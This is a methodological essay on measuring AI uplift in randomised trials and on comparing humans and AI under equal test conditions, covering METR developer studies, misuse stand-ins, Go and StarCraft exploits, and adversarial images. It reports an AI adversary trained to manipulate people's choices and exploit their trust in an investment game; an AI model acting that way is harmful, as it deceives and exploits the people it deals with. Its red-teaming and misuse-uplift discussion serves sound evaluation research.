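The measured difference is 7 points. In general, if a share c of the controls use AI and a share n of the AI group do not,

measured difference = true uplift × (1 − c − n)

An evaluator who knows both shares can divide the 7 points by 0.7 to recover the 10. This works here because AI helps everyone equally and group assignment affects results only through AI use. If the benefit varies, the calculation gives the average effect for people whose AI use depends on their assignment. That average excludes people who would use AI in either group.

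If the question is what happens when people gain access to AI, participants who ignore it are part of the answer, and access raises success by 9 points, from 30% to 39%. Secret AI use by the controls is an error whichever effect is being measured, because the control group no longer shows how people perform without AI. The true effect is therefore 10 points for using AI and 9 for having access to it, but the trial's measured effect is 7.

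AI use in the control group probably explains little of Hong and colleagues' null result. They blocked language models on the control group's devices and network, and only 4 of the 76 controls reported using AI, each in no more than a quarter of sessions. Even if those four had used it in every session, a 10-point effect would have shrunk by only about half a point. Controls may have under-reported their use, but only extensive under-reporting would change this conclusion.

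### Expectations, baselines and skill

*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Several worried that participants in the control group would cheat by using AI. One pointed out that the control group in a drug trial usually can't get the drug, whereas anyone with internet access can probably find a chatbot. Paying participants for good results makes the trial more realistic but gives the control group a reason to cheat. Some practitioners suggested an amnesty at the end, when participants could admit to using AI without losing their pay.

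Participants also know whether they have AI, whereas organisers of a game match can sometimes hide whether the opponent is an AI. Drug researchers can give a control group a placebo, but there is no convincing equivalent for a chatbot. People who expect the AI to be useful may try harder with it, and controls who feel disadvantaged may give up sooner. Paskov and colleagues point out that researchers must decide whether such expectations are a distortion or a normal part of how people use AI. They distort a study of what the model can contribute, but a forecast of results in an office should include them if workers there would have similar expectations.

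The baseline also shifts, because the control group's ordinary tools keep improving. Search engines now show AI-written summaries, and programmers had automatic code completion before they had chatbots. Suppose people score 30% with an old search engine, 40% with one that includes AI summaries, and 50% with a chatbot. The chatbot's uplift is 20 points over the first baseline and 10 over the second. One practitioner described this as a "boiling frog" problem, in which a series of studies that always used the latest tools as the baseline could each report a small gain while people's total capability rose substantially.

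Participants' uneven skill with AI is the difficulty most closely related to the choice between ordinary use and hard elicitation. A practitioner at an AI company expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. Researchers can measure this skill beforehand and balance it between the groups, or train everyone first. Training makes the result more informative about what practised users could do, but less informative about what untrained people do now.

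Another practitioner said that safety studies often confuse these two questions. They measure how well people use a model today, but the decision is whether to release a model that people will spend years learning to use.

These interviews are better evidence that the problems occur than of how large they are. The researchers contacted 53 people. Sixteen agreed to take part, and only one of them worked at an AI company. The studies the interviewees discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000.

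### Developers who were slower with AI

METR has run into several of these problems in its trials with software developers. In the first, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 experienced developers who completed 246 tasks on their own projects. The researchers randomly allowed or banned AI for each task, so every developer worked under both conditions. They measured the change in working time as

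S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI banned) − 1

Developers predicted that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%, but it increased that time by 19%. After the study, they still believed that AI had cut it by 20%.

Developers could choose whether to use AI on the tasks where it was allowed. A developer who used it only when it would save time could hardly have been slower with the option than without it. The slowdown therefore reflects the developers' choices as well as the quality of the tools. They may have misjudged when AI would help, as their estimates suggest, or preferred a slower way of working that took less effort. Becker and colleagues found evidence for five possible contributors to the slowdown but could not entirely rule out some influence from the experiment itself.

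The result applies to developers who knew their projects very well, having worked on them for five years on average, and who used tools such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It isn't evidence that those developers could write better software than the AI, because the AI did not do the tasks alone. It is also too old to show how current tools affect developers.

### Why METR changed the design

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR no longer trusts the trial's design to measure the effect of AI.

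| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. The larger problem is that developers chose which tasks to submit, knowing that METR might ban AI on any of them. When METR (2026) surveyed them, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer said they avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

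Suppose 100 tasks each take 10 hours without AI, and AI cuts 60 of them to 9 hours and the other 40 to 5 hours. The total time falls from 1,000 hours to 740, a saving of 26%. If developers withhold half of the 40 tasks where AI helps most, the time for the remaining 80 falls from 800 hours to 640, a saving of 20%. If they withhold all 40, the measured saving is only 10%. Random assignment cannot correct for this, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

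Some developers stayed out of METR's trial because they did not want to work without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Others submitted tasks but were less likely to finish the ones where METR banned AI, and one developer finished none of those.

METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the time saved, which fits the evidence about which developers and tasks were missing. But other errors could make the estimates too high. For example, some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, which made their time hard to record. If they recorded too little time for the original task, the savings would look larger than they were.

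### Fixed tasks and other remedies

Researchers can prevent participants from withholding tasks by giving everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-times speed-up.

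Nobody had to work without AI, which should make people more willing to take part. But the 1.8 figure compares a newer model with an older one, so it does not measure how much faster either group was than people without AI. It also comes from a single task, and developers might gain more or less from Fable 5 on work they chose themselves.

Time limits can hide part of an uplift even on fixed tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), people tried to reproduce the results of 20 scientific papers using the papers' code, with or without an AI agent. The agent roughly halved the time this took. But a fifth of the sessions without AI reached the three-hour limit before the person finished, while every session with AI finished within it.

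Suppose four people working without AI take 2 hours each and a fifth would need 6. Stopping the fifth person at 3 hours lowers the group's average from 2.8 hours to 2.2. If the AI group averages 1.1 hours, the measured speed-up is 2 times, but the true speed-up is about 2.5 times.

Surveys don't need a control group, and METR (2026) regards them as a flawed but useful addition to trials. Their main weakness is that people struggle to answer complex numerical questions accurately. Developers in the 2025 trial, for example, wrongly estimated that AI had saved them a fifth of their time. Records of how people already use AI cover far more work, but without random assignment it is hard to separate the benefits of AI from differences between people who choose to use it and those who don't.

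### Stand-ins for real misusers

The choice of participants matters most in studies of misuse, because researchers can't recruit a sample of real attackers. They have to use stand-ins, such as students or expert red teamers, and each kind of stand-in can introduce a different error.

Testing a model with novices may make it look safer than it is, because a determined misuser could do better with it. Novices may give up after a poor answer, miss an error that a trained person would catch, or never learn which model is best for the job. Novices paid by the hour also have less reason to persist than someone who badly wants the result.

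Expert red teamers may make the danger from an ordinary misuser look greater than it is, because they bring skills that such a person lacks. They can also make uplift look too small. Suppose that AI raises novices' success rate from 5% to 15% and experts' from 70% to 75%. Using the experts' 75% to estimate what a malicious beginner could achieve would greatly exaggerate the danger, but treating their 5-point uplift as the most that AI could add for anyone would miss the novices' 10-point gain.

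A red team usually has no control group, so its attack success rate does not measure how much the AI added to what the team's members could already do. Even if the team obtains a dangerous answer, a novice might not be able to obtain the same answer or act on it.

"Expert" can also refer to knowledge of the subject or to skill in getting good output from AI. Someone who is skilled with AI but knows nothing about the subject may be the best stand-in for a misuser who has no scientific training but is willing to learn how to use the tools. Zhang and colleagues' participants included a few people close to this description, since some of the biology novices had experience in testing models and writing prompts. A study to separate the effects of the two skills would recruit people with each combination of them and give a random half of each group access to AI.

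Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend starting from an explicit threat model, which describes who the misuser is, what they want and what resources they have. Novices are reasonable participants if the misuser is an untrained person acting alone, though giving them expensive equipment would make the test unrealistic. They are poor stand-ins for an organised group with money and specialists. Even a well-matched study covers only the pathway it tests, and as one of the practitioners told Paskov and colleagues, finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule it out on the others.

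Averages may also miss the people who matter most. Suppose that one novice in 100 would discover a way of using a model that makes a dangerous task much easier. A trial with 77 people in its AI group would have a 46% chance of including no such novice (0.99^77). Even if one took part, their success would raise the group's success rate by only 1.3 percentage points, far too little to distinguish from chance. A red team can look for the method directly, but finding it would not show whether one novice in 100 or one in a million would discover it.

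## Giving humans and AI systems equal test conditions

A person and an AI system can take the same test under very different conditions. A program may receive a list of everything on a game's map while its human opponent looks at a screen, or a tester may attack the program hundreds of times but try the same trick on a person only once. These differences make failures hard to interpret, because a failure may mean that the system lacks an ability or only that the test conditions kept it from using an ability it has. Researchers disagree about which of these a successful attack shows.

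### Performance and competence

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. For example, babies stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on something, as if surprised, which suggests that they know something about gravity. They still drop their favourite toys because they have poor control of their hands.

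The distinction can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised near people do not learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. When researchers taught one chimpanzee sign language instead, it picked up some words and short phrases but never the grammar. This makes it more likely that chimpanzees really lack the ability to learn human language.

Firestone suggests giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or fitting the task to each. Some image classifiers label a meaningless pattern as a crossword puzzle. A person would call it black and white bars, but the classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels. Zhou and Firestone gave people a similar limit by having them choose from a short list that included the classifier's label, and people chose that label more often than they would have by chance.

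How closely people agree with the classifier may depend on which labels they can choose from. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* describes an experiment that offered people only labels that resembled the picture. For an orange curve that the classifier called a volcano, the choices were lighter, missile, table lamp and volcano. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) summarises the earlier paper as arguing that the agreement is weak and depends on the images and the experiment's design.

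The best argument for Firestone's view of exploits is that a search for weaknesses tends to find situations where a practical limit matters most. For example, when researchers let KataGo search longer, it found a winning move in eight of ten positions it had previously misplayed. A person who blunders in a hurry may also find the right move with more time.

The best argument against this view is that skill at Go includes noticing when a large group is about to die. KataGo had the same information about the board as its opponents and calculated far more than any person could, yet it kept losing ring-shaped groups that a beginner might have saved. It sometimes chose a losing move even after examining a billion positions. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, applies a similar standard to StarCraft, observing that professionals don't win tournament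 matches by making an opponent repeat the same obvious mistake. A repeatable exploit reveals a weakness that people assume a program with a high average score doesn't have.

Firestone accepts that machines still fail some fair tests. In one study, nine image-recognition networks learned to tell whether two shapes were touching but did little better than chance at telling whether they were the same, which people find easy. The networks and people chose between the same two labels, so a restricted list of answers could not explain the failure.

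By this standard, the crossword label is weak evidence of a missing ability, while the ring attack is good evidence of a narrow one.

### Evidence that separates the two explanations

Further training can help distinguish a missing ability from an awkward test, but the results are easy to misread. Many networks classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant because they rely on texture. When researchers retrained some of these networks on pictures in which texture was useless, the networks began to use shape. Because retraining changes a network, this result shows only that they could learn to use shape. Firestone goes further and concludes that they could use it all along but had never needed to. A failure that persists after further training is more informative. The defended Go programs learned to stop one ring attack and then lost to variations on it, which suggests that they had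 not learned the general idea.

If an attack also works on systems that other teams built, the weakness probably has a shared cause, such as training by self-play. This result helps show how widely a conclusion applies, but it is weaker evidence of whether the cause is a missing ability, because separately built systems can also share a practical limit.

An average score is less misleading when an exploit is hard to find. Finding KataGo's ring weakness took a large training run, so its results in ordinary play had been a good guide to its strength for years. If any skilled player could have found the weakness within a few games, those results would soon have worsened.

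Korzekwa gives three possible explanations for AlphaStar's live loss to Komincz: the new version had to move a camera around the map, it had trained for half as long as the versions that beat him, or AlphaStar had always had obvious flaws and Komincz needed a few games to find one. Korzekwa thinks the first two are more likely. A rematch against the earlier versions could have tested this. If the same raids had beaten them too, the weakness could have been explained without the camera or the shorter training.

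Evaluators should also check whether comparable people fail. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging a machine against an inflated idea of what people can do. Running the same kind of attack on people would correct this, but it is difficult.

### Attacking a person is harder than attacking a program

A tester can copy a frozen system, attack it thousands of times and restore it to its starting state after each attempt. A person learns, tires and remembers. Suppose a trick has a 60% chance of fooling either a program or a person on the first attempt. The program's chance stays at 60%, while the person's halves with every attempt. In 20 attempts, the expected numbers of successes are

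Program: 20 × 0.6 = 12

Person: 0.6 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) ≈ 1.2

The success rates are therefore 60% and 6%, although the person and the program were equally easy to fool at first. A researcher asking whether people and the program share a blind spot should compare first attempts. A company that will use the program without letting it learn from attacks should compare all 20 attempts, because the person's ability to learn is a real advantage.

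Memory also affects people on ordinary tasks. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, gave 521 people and three AI models puzzles with several correct answers. People's choice of answer depended noticeably on how they had solved a related puzzle just before, while the models' choices hardly did. Question order can therefore matter more for people than for AI.

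Attackers also know much more about a program's workings than about a person's. To make an adversarial image, they usually use a network's internal parameters to calculate which small pixel changes will make the network mislabel it. Nobody can do this with a brain, so Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, made images that fooled ten networks at once, hoping that these would also mislead people. They gave each network an extra layer that blurred the images roughly as the human eye does.

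The researchers showed 38 people images for 63 or 71 milliseconds each. In one test, participants had to say whether an animal was a cat or a dog. For comparison, the researchers also flipped the same pixel changes upside down before adding them, which kept the amount of visual noise but broke its alignment with the picture.

Of the 35 people who classified cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the adversarial images than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate than on the upside-down controls. Veerabadran and colleagues report that errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points over the controls across all the image groups. Their participant count for each group matches the original study's, so their figure probably comes from the same data rather than a replication.

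In another test, neither available label was correct. A participant might have to choose between "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane that the researchers had altered to make the networks classify it as a dog. People chose the target label ("dog" in this example) more often than chance, so the changes did more than make the pictures harder to see.

The attacks worked far better on machines, succeeding 57% to 89% of the time against two networks that the researchers had not used to make the images. With unlimited time, the images generally did not fool people. Elsayed and colleagues point out that this could be because people are more robust, or because they have other weaknesses that an attack designed for such networks cannot reveal.

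Veerabadran and colleagues later found a small effect without a time limit. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people compared two almost identical versions of a picture and chose the one that looked more like a cat, for example. They chose the version the network favoured about 4 to 6 percentage points more often than chance. This is good evidence that people are sensitive to some of the same patterns. But participants had to choose one of the two, and a slight preference is a much smaller error than mistaking an elephant for a clock.

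### Steering people's choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained an adversary against a model of human choices, because training it directly on people would have been too slow and would have exhausted them. They first trained a neural network on records of ordinary play to predict how people choose. They then froze this network, trained the adversary against it, and tested the adversary on new participants.

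Choosing the best version of one adversary shows how much practice this required. The researchers compared 18 training set-ups at nine stages of training, with 2,000 simulated games for each comparison:

18 × 9 × 2,000 = 324,000 games

At five minutes a game, a person would need about three years without sleep to play them all, not counting the training itself.

In the first experiment, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a reward. The adversary set in advance which squares would give a reward, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each over the whole game. To make people prefer one square, the target, it placed rewards there when people were likely to choose it. It placed rewards on the other square when people were unlikely to choose that one, so they missed many of them.

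The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen both squares equally often. This shows that the adversary could steer people, but it is weak evidence that they reasoned poorly. Participants saw the target give rewards more often, so preferring it was sensible.

People made clearer mistakes in the second experiment. They had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and do nothing when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare symbols. People made an average of 11.7 errors in 350 trials when the adversary chose the timing, compared with 9.5 when it was random.

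In the third experiment, people could invest money with the adversary, which received three times the investment and decided how much to return. A version trained to maximise its own earnings began with generous repayments, cut them sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than an adversary that repaid random amounts. Another version, trained to make both sides' earnings equal, narrowed the gap between them.

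Like the Go adversary, these attacks worked less well against players they weren't trained to exploit. In the two-square game, the adversary trained to steer people got a simple learning algorithm to choose the target square only 55% of the time. The adversary trained against that algorithm got it to choose the target square 73% of the time, but succeeded only 58% of the time against the model of human choice.

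Later work supports the general approach, though it does not directly replicate Dezfouli and colleagues' experiment. The two-square game comes from a competition that *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) launched to compare mathematical models of choice with psychological rules of thumb as ways of influencing people. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that a model-based method worked best.

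People clearly have weaknesses that a machine can find. None of these experiments produced a failure as reliable as KataGo's loss of the ring of stones, but the attackers had much less access to their targets. We can't tell from the results how exploitable a person would be if an attacker could copy that person and practise against the copy for as long as the Go adversary did against KataGo.

### Conditions to equalise or report

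In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) list seven ways a game between a person and an AI can be unequal: what each side sees, what actions it can take, its experience, the knowledge it has received from others, its computing power, its emotions and its common sense. They argue that a completely fair match would require an AI essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human. An evaluator can still equalise the conditions that matter for a particular question and report the differences that remain.

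| Condition | How to make it equal | What to report otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Same information, controls and answer options | What each side could see and do |
| Time | Same limit for each move or question | Both limits and the computing used |
| Preparation | Same hours of study and practice | Hours, materials and any tuning for this opponent |
| Knowledge of the opponent | Both sides see past games, or neither does | What each side knew, including whether people knew they faced an AI |
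| Attempts | Same number and same rule for choosing the result | Every attempt, including failures |
| Chance to learn | Both sides meet each task once, or both can learn from earlier attempts | The order of tasks, rest breaks and what the AI retained |

A simple measure such as average speed can hide an unequal interface. In one of AlphaStar's wins, it averaged 180 actions a minute and its opponent, Komincz, averaged 270. But Korzekwa found that Komincz reached his top speed early in the game by switching repeatedly between groups of units without giving them new orders. AlphaStar was fastest in battles. Across the five matches against Komincz, it exceeded 500 actions a minute in combat six times, for more than five seconds each time. Korzekwa found no professional who was clearly that fast in combat.

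Equal knowledge of the opponent is harder to define. IBM prepared openings for Deep Blue to use against Kasparov in 1997, while Kasparov had no access to Deep Blue's recent games. Canaan and colleagues ask whether a human in this position should be able to study the program's games, or even its code. The prepared openings never came up in the match, so this inequality probably had little direct effect on the moves, but it could still have affected Kasparov's confidence and choice of openings.

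*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose research experiments, compares them with unusually well-prepared humans. The researchers paid each of 24 experts to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, all with the same time limit, computing budget and AI coding assistant. The baseline is the best human attempt at each task, which makes it demanding. Readers also need to know how many attempts the AI had.

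Which people to test depends on the claim. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI, and testing a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Such a sample would be a good baseline for a claim about people in general, but a poor one for a claim about specialist researchers.

### Human baselines with missing details

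Many published baselines leave out the information needed to check these conditions. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 101 reports that introduced tests for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Only 49 included a human baseline, and 28 gave a human score without saying how many people took part. One stated a time limit, and one gave the screen resolution.

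The researchers also tested how much the missing details matter. They gave 153 people questions from ten of these tests and varied how long each picture stayed on screen and whether people read the question first. These are the results for the 100 people who took the main test online, with two answer options per question:

| Time to view the picture | When people saw the question | Human accuracy |
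|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the picture | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before and after | 68.7% |
| As long as they liked | After the picture | 75.8% |
| As long as they liked | Before and after | 81.0% |

Of the 20 models tested, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse of the picture and didn't know the question. Only six beat those who knew the question and could take their time. A headline that most of the models beat humans would therefore depend on how the people were tested, which most reports omit. Several of the models are old or small, so these counts are weak evidence about the best current AI.

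Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first and letting them take their time, since this is closest to how models take the tests. Even under these conditions, people may score below their ability. On V*, a test of finding small details in large pictures, they scored 61%, while the published human score is 99%. The two scores come from different questions and answer formats, but people may also have been unable to make out small objects on a fixed-size screen. The researchers therefore advise letting people zoom in on such pictures, or reporting that the display limited their score.

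Answer formats can also make a baseline misleading. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) added expert scores to the results Google had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro without a human baseline. The model beat the experts on three of six tests and scored about the same on the others. But on the virology test, the experts had to find every correct answer, while the model had to pick only one. Reed and colleagues disclose this mismatch, which makes the model look better than it would on equal terms.

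A single-answer format can also hide a difference between models. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% on the virology test when they had to pick one answer. When they had to find all the correct answers, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

A reporting standard can reveal such problems, although it cannot make a poor comparison fair. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask companies that use a human baseline to report who took part, how they were recruited, how they scored, how their test differed from the AI's, and what was done to get the participants' best performance. They ask companies without a baseline to explain why and offer another comparison. Citing Wei and colleagues (2025), they also warn against claiming that a model is "above human average" without defining the humans' level of expertise.

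### A worked report for one system

Suppose an evaluator tests Heron, an imaginary program for a two-player board game without draws. The evaluator freezes one version and gives it the same time per move as its opponents.

For the ordinary-play score, 200 experts each play Heron once on a public server without knowing which opponent is the program. They win 20 games, or 10%, and their true win rate is plausibly between about 7% and 15%.

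For the prepared score, the evaluator gives 20 other experts of similar strength a copy of Heron and 40 hours to practise against it, with test games at several points. A separate group spends the same number of hours preparing for a human expert who is about as strong as Heron in ordinary play. This group studies the expert's past games, since it can't practise against a copy.

| Hours of preparation | Players who have found a repeatable exploit | Average score against Heron | Average score against the human expert |
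|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 20 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 1 of 20 | 14% | 11% |
| 10 | 3 of 20 | 21% | 12% |
| 20 | 7 of 20 | 36% | 14% |
| 40 | 12 of 20 | 55% | 16% |

Players who have found an exploit win 85% of their games against Heron, and the others still win 10%. The prepared score after 40 hours is therefore

0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 10% = 55%

The evaluator should report both groups as well as the average, because hardly any individual player has a 55% chance of winning.

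Preparation adds 45 percentage points against Heron but only 6 against the human expert. Some of this difference may come from having a copy of Heron to practise on. To find out how much, the evaluator could give another group only Heron's past games. If that group improved by 15 points, access to the copy would account for about 30 of the 45.

The server's owner should use the 10% figure to decide which players to match with Heron, since most players will play normally. If a tournament lets entrants practise against Heron for a month beforehand, its organiser should plan for the 55% figure and expect some entrants to win nearly every game.

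Heron's developer can use the whole curve to decide how much practice to allow before replacing the program with a new version. With a limit of five hours per player, only about one player in 20 would find an exploit, if players work alone and the new version doesn't share the weakness. The developer also needs to know how quickly an exploit would spread. The evaluator could show the winning games to ten new players and time how long they take to copy the method. If eight of them succeed within an hour, a five-hour limit will offer little protection once someone posts those games online.
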